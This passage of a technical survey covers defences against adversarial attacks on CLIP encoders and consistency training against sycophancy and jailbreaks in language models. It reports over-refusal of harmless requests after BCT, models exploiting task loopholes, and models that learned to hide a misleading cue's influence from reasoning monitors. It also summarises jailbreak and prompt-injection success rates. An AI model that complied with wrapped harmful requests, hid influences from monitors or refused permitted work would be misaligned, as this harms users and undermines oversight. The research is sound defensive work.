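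An earlier defence, TeCoA, fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder by adversarial training on ImageNet, using the class names as text. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two drawbacks in *Robust CLIP*. Training uses only ImageNet's classes, so it can distort the embeddings of everything else. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, so fine-tuning can change that length arbitrarily. LLaVA and similar systems use the embedding without normalising it, so they may stop working well when its length changes.

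Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor the text encoder. It minimises

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| \phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x) \big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder in training and $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ is the original. A training step runs as follows:

1. The original encoder computes the embedding of the clean image $x$.
2. PGD takes ten steps of 1/255 to find an image $z$ within the budget whose new embedding lies far from that target.
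3. The optimiser updates the new encoder to bring the two embeddings together.

As in TRADES, training reduces the same distance that the attack increases. The clean image is itself an allowed choice of $z$, so a low worst-case loss also keeps the clean embedding close to the original one. LLaVA can therefore use the new encoder without being retrained. Two passes over ImageNet were enough, using about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training.

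Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that if two image embeddings are close, their cosine similarities to any text are close:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big| \le \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2 ,$$

where $\psi(t)$ is the embedding of text $t$. If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one lies 0.5 away, no similarity can change by more than 0.1. The proof works for any two vectors, so the same bound applies to an attacked image. It doesn't certify the encoder, because PGD may not find the largest distance.

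### Why a frozen target prevents joint shrinking

In the earlier three-class example, a network trained with ALP could reduce its pairing loss just by shrinking both sets of logits. With a frozen target, the clean vector stays at (4, 1, 0) whatever the new network does. If training multiplies the attacked vector, (1, 3, 0), by $s$, the squared distance becomes

$$(s-4)^2 + (3s-1)^2 = 10s^2 - 14s + 17 .$$

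| Scale $s$ | Both vectors shrink | Frozen clean vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 6.4 | 12.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 15.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 17 |

Rescaling the vector can now lower the loss by less than one point, and shrinking it further raises the loss. To get the loss below 12.1, the network has to change the vector's direction.

A frozen target also rules out an encoder that gives every picture the same embedding. Such an encoder would reduce the distance between clean and attacked embeddings to zero, but its embeddings would be far from the original ones, which differ from picture to picture. A stop-gradient alone offers less protection, because the clean features still come from the network being trained and change with its weights.

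Gradient masking remains possible, so FARE needs the same strong tests as any other defence.

### Results for image encoders

Schlarmann and colleagues tested zero-shot classification with the first two attacks in AutoAttack, APGD-CE and targeted APGD-DLR. The table gives average accuracy over 13 datasets that neither defence used in training.

| Encoder | Training budget | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
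|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE's main advantage is about seven points of clean accuracy. Its robustness is close to TeCoA's, except that it is clearly less robust when the attacker's perturbations can be twice as large as those used in training. On ImageNet itself, where TeCoA had trained with labels, it was well ahead of FARE, with 44.3% accuracy against 33.3% at 4/255.

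The pattern in LLaVA was similar. The captioning score below, CIDEr, measures how closely captions match ones people wrote, and can exceed 100. Both defended encoders were trained at 4/255.

| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO captions, clean | COCO captions, 4/255 | VQAv2 questions, clean | VQAv2 questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
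| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

For these tests, the attacker ran APGD through all of LLaVA several times per image, aiming at different reference answers and dropping each image once its score was low enough. A separate test tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as a false health warning. At 4/255, this attack succeeded on all 150 combinations of image and sentence with the original encoder, and on none with either encoder trained at that budget. The attack ran for 10,000 steps because a 500-step version had been much less effective even against the original encoder.

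These are white-box attacks on the defended models, and FARE adds no component for an attacker to work around, so they come close to adaptive attacks. However, the classification tests included no gradient-free attack. Schlarmann and colleagues found that adversarial images transferred from undefended models had little effect, but feature scattering also resisted such images much better than it resisted AutoAttack. The researchers also tested images designed to make LLaVA answer harmful requests, and describe that evaluation as preliminary and possibly too favourable.

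### Successors to FARE

Several later methods bring text back into training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) adds text guidance to adversarial fine-tuning, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) builds its training attacks using descriptions richer than class names. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) attacks web images and trains CLIP to match them to their original captions, much as in CLIP's original training. On a smaller CLIP encoder with an attack budget of 1/255, its average accuracy over 14 datasets was 56.07% on clean images, 35.13% under PGD and 33.62% under AutoAttack. The 1.5-point gap between the two attacks shows no sign of gradient masking. The budget is too small for a direct comparison with FARE. Using the same kind of loss on ImageNet brought no improvement, so the web images and their captions seem to matter more than the loss.

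*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applies FARE's loss to CLIP's text encoder. Its method, LEAF, trains the encoder to give an altered sentence the same embedding that the original encoder gives the unaltered one. The attack budget is an edit distance $k$, the number of characters the attacker may insert, delete or replace, rather than a limit on pixel changes such as 2/255.

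PGD doesn't apply directly to characters, so LEAF's training attack is a short search. It tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the position that moves the embedding furthest, then tries 50 random characters there. On AG-News, a news topic classification dataset, LEAF raised accuracy at $k = 1$ from 44.5% to 63.3%. The test used Charmer, a more thorough search that ran on the defended encoder and took many times longer per batch than LEAF's. Training on one random edit per sentence, with no search, gave roughly half the gain. Random changes helped far more here than on CIFAR-10, where training with random noise gave almost no robustness.

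### Two kinds of consistency training for language models

A language model may answer a question correctly but change its answer when the user suggests a wrong one (sycophancy). It may also refuse a harmful request but comply when the same request comes inside a role-play or other framing (a jailbreak). In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat both as failures of consistency. They pair each clean prompt with a wrapped prompt, which contains the same request plus the misleading text, and train the model to respond to both the same way.

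Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, matches outputs. The initial model answers the clean prompt, and training then raises the probability of that answer $y$ after the wrapped prompt:

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid p_{\text{wrapped}}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probability for a response.

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, matches internal activations:

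$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\,\big\| h_{\theta,t,\ell}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(p_{\text{clean}}) \big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $h$ is the network's vector for token $t$ (a word or part of a word) after layer $\ell$, and $\theta_0$ is the frozen initial weights. This loss is close to FARE's, but it uses activations at every layer instead of one embedding. BCT's target is also fixed, since the initial model generates the answers before training starts.

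A preliminary experiment suggested that matching activations could work. When Irpan and colleagues copied the clean prompt's activations into a small model's run on the wrapped prompt, the model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying them at a single layer raised the rate to only 65%. Training on every token position was unstable, so ACT compares activations only on the identical tokens at the end of the two prompts.

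BCT and ACT use wrapped prompts from a list that the developer prepares. Unlike ALP, TRADES and FARE, they have no inner maximisation, so training doesn't search for the wrapper that changes the current model's behaviour most. In this respect, they are closer to stability training than to adversarial training.

### Which form worked better, and at what cost

To reduce sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions with a wrong suggestion from the user and tested them on MMLU, a broad exam for language models. ACT and BCT did about equally well. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, avoided the suggested answer 67.8% of the time before training, 80.1% after ACT and 79.5% after BCT, and its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions rose slightly with both methods. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0% and had less room to improve. It reached 86.7% with ACT, losing 2.5 points of MMLU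 accuracy, and 89.2% with BCT, losing 1.2 points.

For jailbreaks, they kept only training examples in which the model refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one, leaving 830 to 1,330 per model. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain harmful requests, while XSTest and WildJailbreak supply harmless ones that look harmful.

| Model | Training | ClearHarm, attacks that succeed | WildguardTest, attacks that succeed | XSTest, harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered |
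|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |

BCT stopped far more jailbreaks, but it made the Gemini model refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Some milder BCT settings reduced these refusals but improved safety less. Irpan and colleagues report that ACT had almost no effect on harmless requests. Gemini's eight-point drop on XSTest may be an exception, but that test has only 86 prompts and the confidence intervals overlap.

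Combining both losses on Gemini gave almost the same result as BCT alone. The two losses also change the network differently. In the sycophancy experiments on Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the answers more consistent but moved the activations on clean and wrapped prompts further apart, so similar behaviour does not require similar activations.

The jailbreak tests included some wrappers not used in training, but all the wrappers came from fixed collections. Nobody optimised an attack against the trained models, so these figures are comparable as evidence to ALP's accuracy under a short PGD run.

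### Tests with adaptive attackers

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, filled that gap for five open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They tested each model against a fixed set of jailbreaks and an adaptive attacker optimised separately for each combination of model and defence. Each cell gives the success rate of the fixed attacks, then that of the adaptive attacker.

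| Model | No defence | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12%, 94% | 5%, 1% | 0%, 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 18%, 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63%, 100% | 2%, 14% | 51%, 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 74%, 88% | 11%, 33% | 14%, 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30%, 97% | 1%, 0% | 0%, 15% |

In these tests, ACT did better than BCT, the reverse of what Irpan and colleagues found. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that BCT has to teach a reasoning model to reproduce hundreds or thousands of reasoning tokens, while ACT acts on about six tokens just before the reasoning begins. The amount of data may also have contributed, since Shah and colleagues trained on about 100 jailbreak pairs per model, roughly a tenth of what Irpan and colleagues used. The earlier tests of Gemini were also run with its reasoning switched off.

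ACT also lowered MMLU accuracy by 3 to 8 points here, compared with at most 2.4 for BCT. Both methods penalised changes to the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, which should have limited the loss.

On Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, the adaptive attacker succeeded less often than the fixed attacks, although it had 40 attempts at each request. A sufficiently strong adaptive attack should do at least as well as a fixed list, so this one evidently missed some attacks that would have worked. The very low success rates elsewhere in the table may be too optimistic for the same reason. Shah and colleagues also note that they did not test white-box attacks, which have access to the model's gradients and might evade both defences.

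Both defences did much worse against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or other data the model processes. With ACT, fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against Qwen3-8B 0.7% of the time, while the adaptive attacker succeeded on 59.3% of test examples. For BCT, the figures were 2.5% and 94.4%. Part of the gap arises because the fixed figure is an average over attack types, while the adaptive figure counts an example as broken if any of eight attempts works. On Gemma-4-E4B, the adaptive attacker succeeded on at least 96% of examples against either defence.

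### Choosing what to match

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests two further internal targets. One method matches the hidden states inside each layer's feed-forward block, using cosine distance. The other matches attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier one. Both use the original model as the reference. Both methods beat BCT on sycophancy, and attention matching gave about the same protection against jailbreaks as ACT.

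Internal matching failed in two other settings where BCT worked. In the first, the user keeps rejecting the model's answers until its replies start to resemble distress. BCT reduced such replies to almost none, while all three internal methods made them more common than in the untrained model. In the second, the manipulation comes after the prompt, in the opening words of the model's own answer. BCT eliminated its measured effect, but the internal losses provided almost no training signal, probably because these models process text from left to right. Later text therefore cannot change the activations on the prompt, so they already match. Neither setting was tested with adaptive attacks.

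Matching whole outputs has its own drawback, since it can make a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring. A model that writes out its reasoning may mention that the user suggested an answer, which helps anyone monitoring it. BCT trains the model towards reasoning from a clean prompt, where there is no suggestion to mention. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which a misleading cue still changed the model's answer. It found that two open models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT than before, so they had partly learned to hide its influence.

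Imran and colleagues propose to match only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. Suppose a model picks the suggested answer in 40% of its responses to the wrapped prompt and 5% of those to the clean one. Each response to the wrapped prompt then earns the reward

$$-(p_{\text{wrapped}} - p_{\text{clean}})\,(T - p_{\text{wrapped}}),$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response follows the suggestion and 0 if it does not. Following it earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and ignoring it earns +0.14. The reasoning doesn't enter the reward. On kinds of cue that training had not included, this method reduced sycophancy as much as BCT on one model and more on the other, and the models went on mentioning the cue about as often as before. It was less effective than BCT on the kind of cue used in training, and one model did mention that cue less often afterwards. Training needed 64 questions instead of about 2,000, but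 256 sampled responses for each. The test cues were fixed, not adaptive.

### When the clean answer is wrong

Training a model to match a frozen original can pass on the original's faults along with its strengths. FARE trains CLIP to preserve the original's outputs on clean images, including its mistakes. In language models, this kind of training can reinforce bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied ACT and BCT to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. In models that exploited loopholes in their tasks, ACT reduced the behaviour by an average of 55 percentage points and BCT by 49. In sycophantic models, ACT increased sycophancy by 19 points and BCT by 10, although the BCT result varied a lot between runs.

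Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the models each group started with. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts, so training spread that behaviour. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models and, for jailbreaks, removed every example in which the model did not refuse the clean request. Developers should therefore check the clean answers before using them as targets.

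### What carries over from image classifiers

The lessons about testing apply to these models almost unchanged. Resisting a fixed set of jailbreaks is weak evidence of robustness, just as resisting a short PGD run is, and evaluations need to count repeated attempts as they count restarts. The large drop in robustness against prompt injection also resembles ALP's drop under longer attacks.

The perturbation budget used for images doesn't transfer to text. An image within 4/255 of a photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the correct label is known. In text, changing one character can turn one word into another. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore barred edits that create new English words. Without that rule, training to ignore edits lowered CLIP's clean ImageNet accuracy to 65.5%, compared with 74.7% for the FARE model they started from. Replacing whole words is even riskier, and they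 cite an attack study in which 56.5% of the successful changes altered the sentence's meaning.

Jailbreaks and misleading suggestions have no numerical budget, because the added text can be longer than the request, so an evaluator can't plot success against ε or certify every allowed change. It is also less clear that the model should ignore the added text. A user who mentions being a nurse or a beginner may need a different answer, and Irpan and colleagues warn that their training could make a model ignore too much.

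Success is also harder to score. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores badly because its answers are checked against labels, but a language model that refuses everything gets a perfect score against jailbreaks. The attack success rate therefore means little without the share of harmless requests that the model still answers. Both numbers usually depend on another language model's judgement. When Irpan and colleagues checked their judge by hand on a deliberately difficult sample, they agreed with it 91% of the time about whether an answer was unsafe, but only 79% of the time about whether the model had refused a harmless request.
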